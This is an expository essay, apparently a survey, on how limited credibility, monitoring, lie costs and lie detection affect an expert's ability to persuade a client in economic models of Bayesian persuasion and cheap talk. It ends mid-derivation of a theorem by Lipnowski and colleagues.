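# Does limited credibility help an expert? Disclosure, monitoring and the value of a reputation for honesty

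## The expert, the client and a report that costs nothing to send

The economic theory of strategic communication studies advice from people who have a stake in how others use it. A broker knows more about an asset than an investor does, and earns a fee when the investor trades. A mechanic can tell whether a car needs a new engine when its owner can't, and earns more from replacing the engine than from a small repair. The informed party is the expert and the uninformed party is the client (many papers call them the sender and the receiver). The client knows what the expert wants and interprets every report accordingly.

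What the expert gains from reporting therefore depends on how far the client can rely on the report. Credibility measures this as the probability that the report follows a rule the expert announced in advance, rather than being chosen after the expert has seen the facts. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, prove that if the expert cares only about what the client does, lower credibility never raises the expert's best equilibrium payoff, even though it gives the expert more freedom to shade the report. The payoff sometimes drops suddenly as credibility falls, and the client can gain from the lower credibility. Outside checks can supply credibility, and so can a reputation for honesty, within limits.

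A small example shows the two extremes, where the client can rely on the announced rule completely or not at all.

### An example with a prior of 1/4

The state of the world is either high or low. Before any report, the expert and the client both think it is high with probability 1/4, which is called the prior. The client then decides whether to act. The client gains 1 from acting if the state is high, loses 1 from acting if it is low, and gets 0 from doing nothing. A client who thinks the state is high with probability $\mu$ expects $\mu-(1-\mu)=2\mu-1$ from acting, and so acts only if $\mu$ is at least 1/2. Whatever the state, the expert earns 1 if the client acts and 0 otherwise, so the expert's expected payoff is the probability that the client acts.

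The set-up closely resembles the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), *Bayesian Persuasion*, where a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prior probability of guilt in that example is 0.3.

A reporting rule fixes the chance of each message in each state. Write $\pi(m\mid H)$ for the chance of message $m$ when the state is high and $\pi(m\mid L)$ for its chance when the state is low. A client who knows the rule and receives $m$ revises the prior by Bayes's rule:

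$$\mu_m=\frac{\tfrac14\,\pi(m\mid H)}{\tfrac14\,\pi(m\mid H)+\tfrac34\,\pi(m\mid L)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the state is high and $m$ arrives, and the denominator is the total probability that $m$ arrives. If a rule always produces the message "high" in the high state and produces it half the time in the low state, the client's belief after "high" is $\tfrac14/(\tfrac14+\tfrac38)=2/5$. This is above the prior of $\tfrac14$, but the client still doesn't act.

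Under any rule, the client's revised beliefs (the posteriors) must average to the prior. The belief after each message times the probability of that message is the probability that the state is high and that message arrives. Summed over all messages, these products give the probability that the state is high, which is 1/4. So the expert cannot choose a rule that makes the client more optimistic on average, and if one message raises the client's belief, another must lower it.

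Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction. If a set of posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, averages to the prior, some reporting rule will produce exactly those posteriors with those probabilities. Designing a report therefore amounts to choosing how to spread out the client's beliefs, which is much easier to think about.

An equilibrium here means a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which both parties' behaviour meets three conditions. The client's beliefs follow from the expert's actual behaviour by Bayes's rule, the client does what is best given those beliefs, and the expert, in each state, sends a message that is best given how the client responds. The third condition applies only if the expert is free to choose the message, rather than bound to the announced rule.

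### What a binding rule is worth

Suppose first that the expert must follow the announced rule, which is to report truthfully, "high" in the high state and "low" in the low state. The client then acts after "high" and never after "low", and the expert earns 1/4.

The expert can do better by being a little less truthful, sending "high" in every high state and also in a fraction $y$ of low states. After "high", the client believes the state is high with probability $\tfrac14/(\tfrac14+\tfrac34 y)$, which is at least 1/2 as long as $y$ is at most 1/3. At $y=1/3$ the expert sends "high" with probability $\tfrac14+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12$ and the client acts each time, so the expert's payoff doubles to 1/2.

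No other rule does better. The client acts only when its belief is at least 1/2, so if it acts with probability $p$, the average belief is at least $p/2$. Since the average belief is 1/4, $p$ is at most 1/2.

The client knows that only a quarter of states are high and that the expert designed the rule to get as much action as possible. The client reasons correctly but, surprisingly, still acts half the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge similarly convicts 60 percent of defendants, compared with 30 percent under the full truth. The optimal rule reports "high" in every high state and in as many low states as possible while still getting the client to act. This leaves the client exactly indifferent after "high" and certain that the state is low after "low". Acting in all the high states gains the client 1/4 on average and acting in a third of the low ones loses 1/4, so the client is no better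 off than with no report.

The example has the client act at a belief of exactly 1/2, where the client is indifferent. This is harmless here, because the expert can set $y$ slightly below 1/3 and lose almost nothing. In other cases, how the client breaks ties can matter. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, take a judge with the same prior of 1/4 and add a second, harsher sentence, which the judge considers equivalent to the first but the prosecutor likes less than an acquittal. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favor, the best rule is worth 1/2, but the same rule is worth −1/2 if the judge breaks them the other way. The paper also shows that the problem disappears, in models with finitely many states and actions, if every action that is ever a best choice for the client is the client's only best choice at some belief. Acting and not acting both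 meet this condition here.

The commitment value is the expert's best payoff when the rule always binds, which is 1/2 in the example. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can give the expert more, because under any form the client's beliefs average to the prior and the client acts sensibly on them. Requiring that the expert be willing to send the right message can only rule out outcomes.

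### What happens when the expert can change the message

Now the expert announces the same rule, looks at the state, and then sends whatever message seems best. The client can't see whether the message came from the rule.

Suppose the client believes the expert will follow the rule. When the state is low and the rule calls for the message "low", sending it earns the expert 0, while sending "high" earns 1 with no penalty. So the expert sends "high" in every low state, not just a third of them. The client then always receives "high" and learns nothing from it, so the client's belief stays at 1/4 and the client does nothing. A promise to tell the whole truth fails for the same reason.

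Could some cleverer arrangement survive? In this example none can. The expert's payoff from a message is the chance that the client acts on it, and this chance doesn't depend on the state. If one message led to action more often than another, the expert would never send the worse one. All messages that the expert does send must therefore lead to action with the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the client's belief would have to be at least 1/2 after every one of them, and beliefs that are all at least 1/2 cannot average to 1/4. So the client never acts, and the expert earns 0. (The expert may leak a little information in such an equilibrium, having no reason not to, but never enough to change what the client does.)

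Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. As Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*, the talking has no direct effect on anybody's payoff, but the listener's response can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as this one, Sally wants the demanding, better-paid job whether or not she has the ability for it, but her employer wants her in it only if she does. Nothing she says about her ability is therefore informative. They also point out that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message carries no information and the listener ignores it. There are often other equilibria too, so the literature usually looks for the one that is best for the expert. The expert's payoff in that equilibrium, when nothing binds the message, is the cheap-talk value.

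| In the example | Expert's payoff | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 |
| Full truth, binding | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Best rule for the expert, binding | 1/2 | 0 |

Both parties would prefer the expert to be bound to tell the truth, but they cannot arrange it. This is a general problem with cheap talk by experts of this kind. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, one party could be made better off without hurting the other unless the client is certain to take the expert's favourite action. The outcome is therefore inefficient whenever cheap talk influences the client.

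The argument relies on the client being unable to verify the report. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers an expert who gathers evidence privately, without any commitment, and then chooses what to disclose. This expert can hide results but cannot forge them, and still obtains the full commitment value, provided that the expert can always run at least one experiment and the client has a suitable way to punish silence. In the example, the client could punish silence by declining to act. In the cheap-talk case, the expert is harmed by being able to send "high" without evidence.

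Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases where it is a fair approximation to assume that a rule binds. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A school can fix a coarse grading policy before it sees the students' work. Medical journals require researchers to register a randomized trial before they enrol anyone. Somebody had to build each of these institutions, so it is useful to know when they are worth building.

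Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that, apart from knife-edge cases, commitment is valuable to the expert exactly when the best binding rule involves chance, as the one-third does here. To see why chance is necessary, suppose the best rule uses none, so that each state has a fixed message. Then in every state the resulting action must already be the expert's favourite among the actions that the rule ever brings about. Otherwise the expert could improve the rule by occasionally swapping in the message for a better action, rarely enough that the client would still respond as before. But an expert who already gets the favourite action in every state has no temptation to change the message, and so doesn't need commitment. Kamenica and Lin calculate that, with two actions and a great many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all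 possible pairs of preferences.

Commitment can still help an expert who may not randomize. Limited to rules without chance, the expert in the example would announce the full truth and earn 1/4, which is more than 0.

### Two envelopes

The calculations so far used one prior and one threshold. A single graph shows both the commitment value and the cheap-talk value, and the results on partial credibility build on this method.

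Put the client's belief $\mu$ on the horizontal axis. For each belief, plot the most the expert can earn when the client holds that belief and responds optimally. This is the value function $v$. In the example it is a single step:

$$v(\mu)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \mu<\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } \mu\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

A binding rule lets the expert spread the client's beliefs in any way that averages to the prior $\mu_0$, and pays the average of $v$ over those beliefs. If $\tau(\mu)$ is the probability that the client ends up with belief $\mu$, the commitment value is

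$$\hat v(\mu_0)=\max_{\tau}\ \sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,v(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0 .$$

On the graph, this means joining points of $v$ with straight lines and taking the line that is highest at the prior. Doing this at every prior gives the concave envelope of $v$, the lowest concave function that nowhere falls below it. (A function is concave if the straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph.) In the example, the envelope equals $2\mu$ for beliefs up to 1/2 and 1 for higher beliefs, so its height at the prior of 1/4 is 1/2. The line segment above the prior runs from belief 0 to belief 1/2, which are the two posteriors the best rule produces, each with probability 1/2.

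For cheap talk the relevant tool comes from Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*. They replace the average in the formula by the minimum:

$$\bar v(\mu_0)=\max_{\tau}\ \min_{\mu\,:\,\tau(\mu)>0} v(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0 .$$

This formula gives the quasiconcave envelope of $v$, the lowest quasiconcave function that is never below $v$. A function is quasiconcave if its value between any two points is at least the smaller of its values at those points, so it can rise and then fall but cannot fall and then rise. In the example, $v$ is a step that only goes up, so it is already quasiconcave and is its own envelope. The envelope's value at 1/4 is therefore 0. The formula gives the same result because beliefs that average to 1/4 must include one at or below 1/4, where the expert earns nothing.

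An expert who is free to send any message sends only those with the highest payoff, so every message in use must give the same payoff. On the graph, this means the expert can join points with flat lines but not with sloping ones. Only the minimum payoff matters because the expert can lower a higher payoff to match it, by also sending that message in some of the wrong states so that the client trusts it less. The expert has no comparable way to raise the payoff of a bad message.

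Cheap talk achieves nothing in the running example, but it achieves something in an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, where a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if they believe it is the good one with probability at least 3/4, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank earns 0 from the status quo, 1 from the first reform and 2 from the second. Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo, so the think tank gets 0.

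Suppose the lawmaker believed whichever reform the think tank named as good. The think tank would earn 1 from naming the first and 2 from naming the second, so it would always name the second, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium. With cheap talk, though, it can still earn 1, the lower of those two payoffs. It recommends the second reform whenever that one is good and also a third of the time when it isn't. On hearing this recommendation, the lawmaker believes the second reform is good with probability 3/4, is indifferent between passing it and not, and passes it half the time. Both recommendations then give the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it gains nothing by switching between them. If it could bind itself to a rule for its recommendations, it would earn 5/3 on average.

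The value of commitment to the expert is the gap between the two envelopes. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, with finitely many states and actions, the expert gains from commitment at almost every prior unless cheap talk already achieves the highest payoff the expert could get under any belief the client might hold.

### When the cheap-talk envelope applies

The concave envelope gives the commitment value for any expert, but the quasiconcave envelope gives the cheap-talk value only when the expert's payoff depends on the client's action and not on the state. The argument for flat lines used this condition. If one message gives such an expert a higher payoff than another, it does so in every state, so the expert never sends the other.

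The envelope can give the wrong answer when the expert's payoff depends on the state. Suppose the expert shares the client's interests, with a payoff of 1 if the client acts in the high state and −1 if the client acts in the low one. The expert has no reason to lie, so telling the truth is an equilibrium, and its expected payoff is 1/4. The new value function is 0 below a belief of 1/2 and $2\mu-1$ above it. Because it never falls as the belief rises, it is its own quasiconcave envelope, and its value at the prior is 0. The envelope misses the truthful equilibrium because "high" and "low" lead to different payoffs, yet the expert is willing to send each message in the state it describes.

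Between full agreement and an expert who always wants the same thing lies the case that started the literature. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, let the state be a number on a scale and study an expert whose wishes shift with the state but don't coincide with the client's. In a typical version the expert would like the client to believe the number is somewhat higher than it is. Precise reports can't survive this, because the client would discount them and the expert would inflate them further. Vague ones can. In equilibrium the expert reports only which of several intervals contains the number, and the next interval up is too great an exaggeration to be tempting. Crawford and Sobel find that the more alike the two parties' preferences are, the more the client learns, at least if the two settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. (Almost forty years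 later Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to that paper, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem itself was right.)

The mechanic from the beginning is on the simpler side of this line, even though what the car needs matters to its owner. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Information transmission in monopolistic credence goods markets*, study experts who sell treatments whose necessity the client cannot judge even afterwards. Once prices are posted, the mechanic's profit depends only on which repair the owner buys, not on what was wrong with the car. At those prices, the most the mechanic can earn from advice is therefore the value of a quasiconcave envelope at the owner's prior.

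## What credibility means and what it does not

Economists model credibility, written $\chi$, as a number from 0 (cheap talk) to 1 (a rule that always binds). Few real experts fit either extreme. An auditor may check a broker's advice on some days and not on others, and the staff of a testing laboratory may resist pressure from its owner or give in.

### The definition

In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, the expert first announces a reporting rule in public. Chance then determines the state and, independently, whether the rule binds, which it does with probability $\chi$. If the rule binds, the client receives the message it produces in that state. If it does not, the expert sees the state and can send any message. The client sees the message but not whether the rule produced it, and then decides whether to act. Both parties know $\chi$ from the start.

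The expert has the same interests whether bound or free. A bound expert would still like to send "high" in every low state, but can't. Min (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, uses the same device for experts whose preferences can depend on the state. In a standard version of Crawford and Sobel's setting, where cheap talk is vague, Min finds that a partly bound expert can improve on the best cheap-talk outcome with either a rule that involves telling the truth or one that involves sending pure noise.

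Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, interpret $\chi$ in two ways. The first is random monitoring, where a third party checks some reports and makes the expert follow the rule in those. Here $\chi$ is the monitoring intensity, which a regulator can raise by paying for more checks. The second is an institution open to pressure, such as a diagnostic clinic that may distort its results to suit drug vendors. Lipnowski and colleagues use the second reading in their example of a country's leader who commissions a report from the central bank and then secretly pressures it. There $\chi$ measures the bank's independence, which is harder to raise by spending money.

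The mathematics is the same in both cases. The safeguard fixes the message before the client hears anything, rather than punishing the expert afterwards for a bad message.

### The same credibility, with and without trust

It is tempting to read $\chi=0.8$ as "clients believe the expert 80 percent of the time". But what the client believes after a message depends on two other things as well: the rule that the expert announced, and what a free expert would say. Write $\sigma(m\mid H)$ and $\sigma(m\mid L)$ for the chances that a free expert sends $m$ in the high and the low state. In the running example, Bayes's rule gives

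$$\mu_m=\frac{\tfrac14\,[\chi\,\pi(m\mid H)+(1-\chi)\,\sigma(m\mid H)]}{\tfrac14\,[\chi\,\pi(m\mid H)+(1-\chi)\,\sigma(m\mid H)]+\tfrac34\,[\chi\,\pi(m\mid L)+(1-\chi)\,\sigma(m\mid L)]}.$$

Since nobody announces $\sigma$, the client has to infer it from the expert's incentives, which depend on how the client responds to each message. The belief is therefore an outcome of the equilibrium, while $\chi$ is one of its inputs.

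Suppose $\chi=0.8$ and the expert announces a fully truthful rule. If the client acts on "high", a free expert always sends it, so the message arrives with probability 0.4. Half of this probability comes from the rule, which sends "high" only in high states, and half from a free expert, who sends it in every state. The client's belief that the state is high is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 5/8, so the client acts.

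Suppose the expert instead announces the best binding rule, which also sends "high" in a third of low states. The rule produces "high" with probability 0.4 and a free expert adds another 0.2, so two in three "high" messages follow the rule. Even a "high" that certainly followed the rule would raise the client's belief only to 1/2. The free expert's messages lower that to 5/12, so the client will not act on "high".

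| Announced rule, with χ = 0.8 | Share of "high" messages that follow the rule | Belief after "high" | Client's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full truth | 1/2 | 5/8 | acts |
| Best binding rule | 2/3 | 5/12 | does nothing |

(Both rows assume that a free expert always sends "high".)

Credibility is the same under both rules, yet the client always responds to "high" under one and never under the other. The client even ignores the "high" message that is more likely to be untampered, because knowing that a message followed the rule is only useful if the rule itself is informative.

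These outcomes hold in every equilibrium. When the expert has announced the full truth, the client's belief after "high" would be 4/7 even if a free expert always said the opposite of the truth, so the client acts on "high". When the expert has announced the best binding rule, a free expert would always say "high" if the client were at all willing to act on it, and the client would then have no reason to act.

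Limited credibility makes the client doubt some messages more than others. Under the full-truth rule, even though the expert is free with probability 1/5, a client who hears "low" is certain that the state is low, because a free expert would never say "low". If the expert shared the client's interests, a free expert could tell the truth, and the client could fully believe "high" at any level of $\chi$.

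The central-bank example of Lipnowski and colleagues follows the same pattern. A firm thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and will make a large investment only if its belief in a good economy reaches 3/4. If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best rule is for it to report "good" in three-quarters of good states and a quarter of bad ones. Now suppose the bank is independent only with probability 2/3, and the leader always makes it report "good" when it is not independent. Under the same rule, a "good" report raises the firm's belief only to 5/8. If the rule is instead for the bank to reveal the state fully when it is independent, a "good" report raises the belief to exactly 3/4.

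Credibility may also differ between states. For instance, an autocrat may find it easier to influence the press when the economy is rich. Lipnowski and colleagues show that their method needs only a small change to cover such cases. In the running example with the full truth announced, only credibility in the low state matters, because bound and free experts both send "high" in the high state.

### Who knows whether the rule binds

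In the basic model, only the expert learns whether the rule binds, and only after announcing it. In practice, a leader who commissions a report may already know that the bank will give in, but Lipnowski and colleagues show that the expert's best equilibrium payoff is the same if the expert finds out before announcing the rule. An expert who isn't bound can make the same announcement as one who is, and has good reason to if clients see any other announcement as a sign of tampering.

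It matters much more whether the client can see if the expert was bound. Hu and Lei consider a client who can. With prices fixed, the expert then gets the commitment value with probability $\chi$ and the cheap-talk value otherwise, for an expected value of $\chi/2$ in the running example.

Hiding the expert's status from the client can hurt or help the expert. At $\chi=1/2$, the expert earns 1/4 if the client can see the status and nothing if the client can't, because even when the announced rule is fully truthful, a "high" report raises the client's belief that the state is high only to 2/5. At $\chi=0.8$, the expert earns 0.4 if the status is visible, but 1/2 if it is hidden and the announced rule misreports one low state in six. A free expert then benefits from the trust that the bound expert's reports have created.

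Hu and Lei also find that their main results are the same whether a free expert knows the true state or only the result of the announced test. The running example suggests why, since a free expert who always sends "high" doesn't need to know anything.

### Tampering that leaves the totals unchanged

Other papers on limited commitment constrain the expert differently and can reach opposite conclusions. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) build on the fact that outsiders can often observe how many times each message is sent. Employers, for example, may not know how a university graded each student, but they can see how many received an A. Lin and Liu call a rule credible if the expert cannot gain by switching to another rule that sends each message as often as the original does, given how clients respond to each message.

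Lin and Liu use the example of a used-car seller. High-quality cars make up 30 percent of the stock, and buyers want a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller's best binding rule passes every good car and three-sevenths of the bad ones, so 60 percent pass. But an unsold good car is still worth something to the seller. If the seller fails all the good cars and passes an equal number of additional bad ones in their place, it sells as many cars as before and keeps the good ones. Buyers can't detect the swap because the pass rate stays at 60 percent. Lin and Liu show that no informative rule is credible when the seller can gain this way, and no cars are sold.

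A school that gains more from placing an able student than a weak one has no such temptation, because the same swap would cost it money. With two states and two actions, everything turns on one comparison. Consider any rule under which the client sometimes acts in the high state and sometimes does nothing in the low state. Such a rule is credible in Lin and Liu's sense only if

$$u(H,\text{act})+u(L,\text{not act})\;\ge\;u(H,\text{not act})+u(L,\text{act}),$$

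where $u$ is the expert's payoff. For the car seller the left side is 2 and the right side is 3, so the rule fails. For the school they are 2 and 1. With more states and actions, the expert must also be unable to gain from longer chains of swaps.

In the running example both sides equal 1. The expert cares only about how often the client acts, so exchanging a high case for a low one gains nothing. Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible when the expert's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so the expert can earn the full commitment value of 1/2 even though no one enforces the rule. The same expert earns 0 when $\chi=0$ and no totals are visible.

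A client who expects "high" in half of all cases will notice if it appears in every case. The client needs many cases to count, so this offers little help to someone buying a single car from a stranger. The argument also relies on the expert being indifferent. If clients kept responding as before, the expert could send "high" in a random half of cases and earn just as much, so the expert's only reason to follow the announced rule is that leaving it brings no gain.

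### Lies that cost the expert something

Another approach leaves the expert free to send any message but penalises lying. The penalty might be a fine, a bad conscience or, for a long-lived expert, lost future business. Min and Ederer (2025) summarise two such models in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*. In Kartik's 2009 model, the penalty depends on the size of the lie, and most experts exaggerate, but only to a limited degree. In Guo and Shmaya's 2021 model, each message is a claim about probabilities, and the expert incurs a penalty for miscalibrated claims, which are those that differ from what the client should conclude on hearing them.

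These two costs have different effects in the running example. Suppose first that sending "high" in a low state costs the expert $c$, and that no rule binds. If $c$ is above 1, lying costs more than the client's action is worth to the expert, so the expert tells the truth and earns 1/4. If $c$ is below 1, there is an equilibrium in which the expert lies in a third of low states and the client, who is then indifferent, acts on "high" with probability $c$. The expected gain from lying equals its cost, so the expert earns a net payoff only in high states, and the average payoff is $c/4$.

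The expert therefore cannot reach the commitment value of 1/2, however high this cost is, because the cost deters all lies, including those the best binding rule calls for.

A miscalibration cost does not have this drawback. Suppose the expert says "the chance of a high state is 50 percent" in every high state and a third of low states. The true chance after that message is 50 percent, so the expert incurs no cost. If the expert said it in every low state, the true chance would be only 25 percent, and the expert would incur a cost for the difference. Guo and Shmaya find that the expert obtains the commitment payoff if the miscalibration cost is high enough.

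A lying cost also works differently from partial credibility, because the expert always has a choice and weighs the cost each time. With credibility $\chi$, the expert sometimes has no choice and otherwise can lie without penalty.

### Findings the expert can only partly falsify

In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the expert investigates in private, and the findings determine which messages the expert can send. For example, a weak result might not support a strong certificate, but the expert can always stay silent.

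Escudé's worked example also has a prior of 1/4. The expert can obtain a certificate only if the chance of the high state, given the investigation's result, is at least 0.5. The expert earns 0 if the client's belief is below 0.4, 1 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 3 if it is at least 0.8. If the client could watch the investigation, the expert would choose one that leaves the client with a belief of either 0 or 0.8, and would earn about 0.94 on average.

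That plan fails when the expert investigates in private. Suppose the client takes a certificate to mean 0.8. The expert can then run a less demanding investigation that ends at 0 or 0.5, and obtain the certificate half the time instead of 31 percent of the time. The client anticipates this and assumes the worst result that still qualifies for a certificate, which is 0.5. The expert then runs that investigation and earns 1/2.

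Adding a second certificate for findings of at least 0.9 raises the expert's payoff to about 0.83, because the expert can now prove that the news is very good. Escudé shows that greater verifiability works like greater commitment power, provided that the expert can prove something better than the prior. Otherwise, greater verifiability can hurt the expert, because clients who know that the expert could have proved good news no longer take a claim of ignorance at face value.

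The client and the expert may prefer different certificates. In the running example, with a certificate for findings of 1/2 or more, the expert gets the full commitment value of 1/2 and the client gets nothing. If the only certificate is for certainty, the expert has to investigate fully and reveal the result, and each party gets 1/4. In both cases the certificate limits every report, so the client doesn't have to wonder whether a particular report was checked.

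### Flagging lies instead of preventing them

The monitoring that $\chi$ describes replaces a free expert's message with the one the rule requires, and the client never learns of the change. A fact-checker leaves the expert's statement unchanged but may then tell the client that it was false. Better lie detection therefore gives the client a second source of information, so it never raises the payoff of an expert whose rule always binds.

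In Min and Ederer's model, a message is a lie if it doesn't match the state. A detector flags each lie with probability $q$ and never flags the truth. The expert knows $q$ when announcing a binding rule. Being caught matters to the expert only because of what the client learns from it.

Min and Ederer find that the expert lies more as detection improves. In the running example, the client will act on an unflagged "high" as long as undetected lies occur in at most a third of low states. If the detector catches half of all lies, the expert can lie in two-thirds of low states, and undetected lies will still occur in only a third. Detection then has no effect on either party's payoff.

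| Detection rate q | Low states reported as "high" | High states reported as "low" | Expert's payoff | Client's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | all | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 35/36 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| 1 | any | any | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At a detection rate of 2/3, the expert already lies in every low state, so raising the rate further helps the client and hurts the expert.

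Above this point the expert also starts to report some high states as "low". If the detector flags that lie, the client learns that the state is high and acts. Because the detector misses some of these lies, an unflagged "low" is now likely enough to mean a high state that the client acts on it too. The expert can then also send "low" in a few low states, where it is true and so can't be flagged, and the client still acts. At $q=0.8$ this strategy raises the expert's payoff to 5/12, from the 0.4 that always saying "high" would give.

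However, the client's gains from strong detection disappear if the expert may also say "it could be either", which is never a lie. The expert can say this whenever the best binding rule would say "high", and say "low" otherwise. The detector then has nothing to flag, and the expert earns 1/2 however good the detector is. Min and Ederer find that detection is equally useless, even without vague messages, when there are three or more states and the client still has two actions.

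If a weak detector also raises false alarms, flagging a small fraction $r$ of true messages, the expert's payoff in the example falls to $(1-r)/2$, but the client still gains nothing.

Min and Ederer also combine the two kinds of monitoring. The rule binds only with probability $\chi$, and a detector checks for lies. Suppose $\chi=1/2$, which is too low for any rule to persuade the client without a detector. If detection is weak, the expert does best by saying "low" in high states and hoping to be caught, because the client will believe the state is high only if the detector flags a lie. Each party then earns $q/4$, so both would like a better detector.

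Once $q$ reaches 1/3, however, the expert can announce the full truth. A free expert always says "high", but the detector removes enough of the lies to make an unflagged "high" worth acting on. The better detector makes up for the missing credibility, but only the expert benefits. The expert's payoff jumps from about 1/12 to 1/2, and the client's falls from about 1/12 to 0.

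## How the expert's payoff changes with credibility

Without a lie detector, the expert's best payoff in the running example is 0 when credibility $\chi$ is below 2/3 and 1/2 when it is 2/3 or higher. An expert therefore needs credibility of at least 2/3 to do better than one whose rule never binds, and at that level can already do as well as one whose rule always binds.

### The threshold of 2/3

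Suppose the client acts on "high". A free expert then sends "high" in every state, so even if the announced rule is fully truthful, "high" arrives in a fraction $1-\chi$ of low states. With a prior of $\mu_0$, the client's belief after "high" is

$$\frac{\mu_0}{\mu_0+(1-\mu_0)(1-\chi)}.$$

This is at least 1/2 if $(1-\mu_0)(1-\chi)\le\mu_0$, which rearranges to

$$\chi\;\ge\;\frac{1-2\mu_0}{1-\mu_0}.$$

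At a prior of 1/4, the right side is 2/3.

When credibility is below 2/3, no other rule helps, however many messages it uses. A free expert sends only the messages most likely to lead to action. In the low state, one of these messages arrives more than a third of the time, so the probability that the state is low and one of them arrives is above 1/4. The probability that the state is high and one of them arrives is at most 1/4, because the state is high only 1/4 of the time. So after at least one of these messages, the client thinks the low state is more likely and does nothing. These messages are all equally likely to lead to action, so none of them ever does, and the expert earns 0.

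Above 2/3, the expert has some room to spare. The client will act on "high" as long as it arrives in at most a third of low states. A free expert uses up a fraction $1-\chi$ of low states, and the announced rule can use up the rest by producing "high" in a fraction $y$ of low states, where

$$\chi y+(1-\chi)=\tfrac13,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=1-\frac{2}{3\chi}.$$

This fraction is 0 at $\chi=2/3$, 1/6 at $\chi=0.8$ and 1/3 at $\chi=1$. In each case the client acts half the time.

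The threshold depends on how far the expert has to move the client. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, study this two-state, two-action game for any prior and for any belief $t$ at which the client starts to act. The expert gets nothing unless credibility reaches

$$\frac{t-\mu_0}{t\,(1-\mu_0)}.$$

| Prior | Belief at which the client acts | Credibility needed |
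|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 8/9 |
| 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.96 |

An expert who rarely has good news, or whose client is cautious, can have high credibility and still gain nothing from it.

### A central bank and three levels of investment

If only two actions are possible, the expert has no intermediate outcome to aim for, but there is one in the central bank example of Lipnowski and colleagues. The expert is the country's leader, who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The leader's payoff is 0 if the firm invests nothing, 1 if it makes a small investment and 2 if it makes a large one. The firm's profit depends on both its investment and the economy.

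| Investment | Profit in a good economy | Profit in a bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Large | 1 | −1 |

If the firm believes the economy is good with probability $\mu$, it expects $\mu-\tfrac14$ from a small investment and $2\mu-1$ from a large one. It therefore invests nothing when $\mu$ is below 1/4, makes a small investment when $\mu$ is between 1/4 and 3/4, and makes a large one when $\mu$ is above 3/4. The prior is 1/2, so without a report the firm makes a small investment and the leader earns 1.

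Cheap talk cannot improve on this, because the leader's value function only steps upwards. If the bank's reporting rule always binds, the leader can earn 3/2 by leaving the firm with a belief of 1/4 half the time and 3/4 the other half. For credibility between 0 and 1, neither envelope is enough by itself, so Theorem 1 of Lipnowski and colleagues combines them.

### The theorem, step by step

Take any equilibrium and sort the messages by how much the expert earns from each. Call the messages that earn the most the top messages. A free expert sends only top messages, so any other message must come from a bound expert. (A bound expert may send top messages too.) Let $k$ be the total probability of the other messages, $\beta$ the client's average belief after them, and $\gamma$ the client's average belief after top messages. Beliefs must average to the prior, so

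$$k\beta+(1-k)\gamma=\mu_0.$$

The expert would like top messages to arrive mainly in states where they are true, but a free expert sends one whatever the state. For each state $\theta$, the probability that the state is $\theta$ and a top message arrives must therefore be at least the probability that the state is $\theta$ and the expert is free:

$$(1-k)\,\gamma(\theta)\;\ge\;(1-\chi)\,\mu_0(\theta).$$

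This is the credibility constraint, where $\gamma(\theta)$ and $\mu_0(\theta)$ are the probabilities of $\theta$ under $\gamma$ and the prior. In the running example, the threshold of 2/3 comes from the constraint for the low state.

The expert gets the same payoff from every top message, as in cheap talk, so the highest payoff available from these messages is $\bar v(\gamma)$, the value of the quasiconcave envelope at $\gamma$.

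The other messages can earn different amounts, because no free expert has to be willing to send them. The expert can join their points with sloping lines, as under full commitment. But none of them can earn more than a top message, because a free expert would switch to it. The expert therefore has to cap the value function at the top messages' payoff before drawing any lines:

$$v_\gamma(\mu)=\min\{v(\mu),\,\bar v(\gamma)\}.$$

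If $\hat v_\gamma$ is the concave envelope of this capped function, the other messages can earn at most $\hat v_\gamma(\beta)$ on average.

Weighting the two parts by their probabilities and choosing the best combination gives

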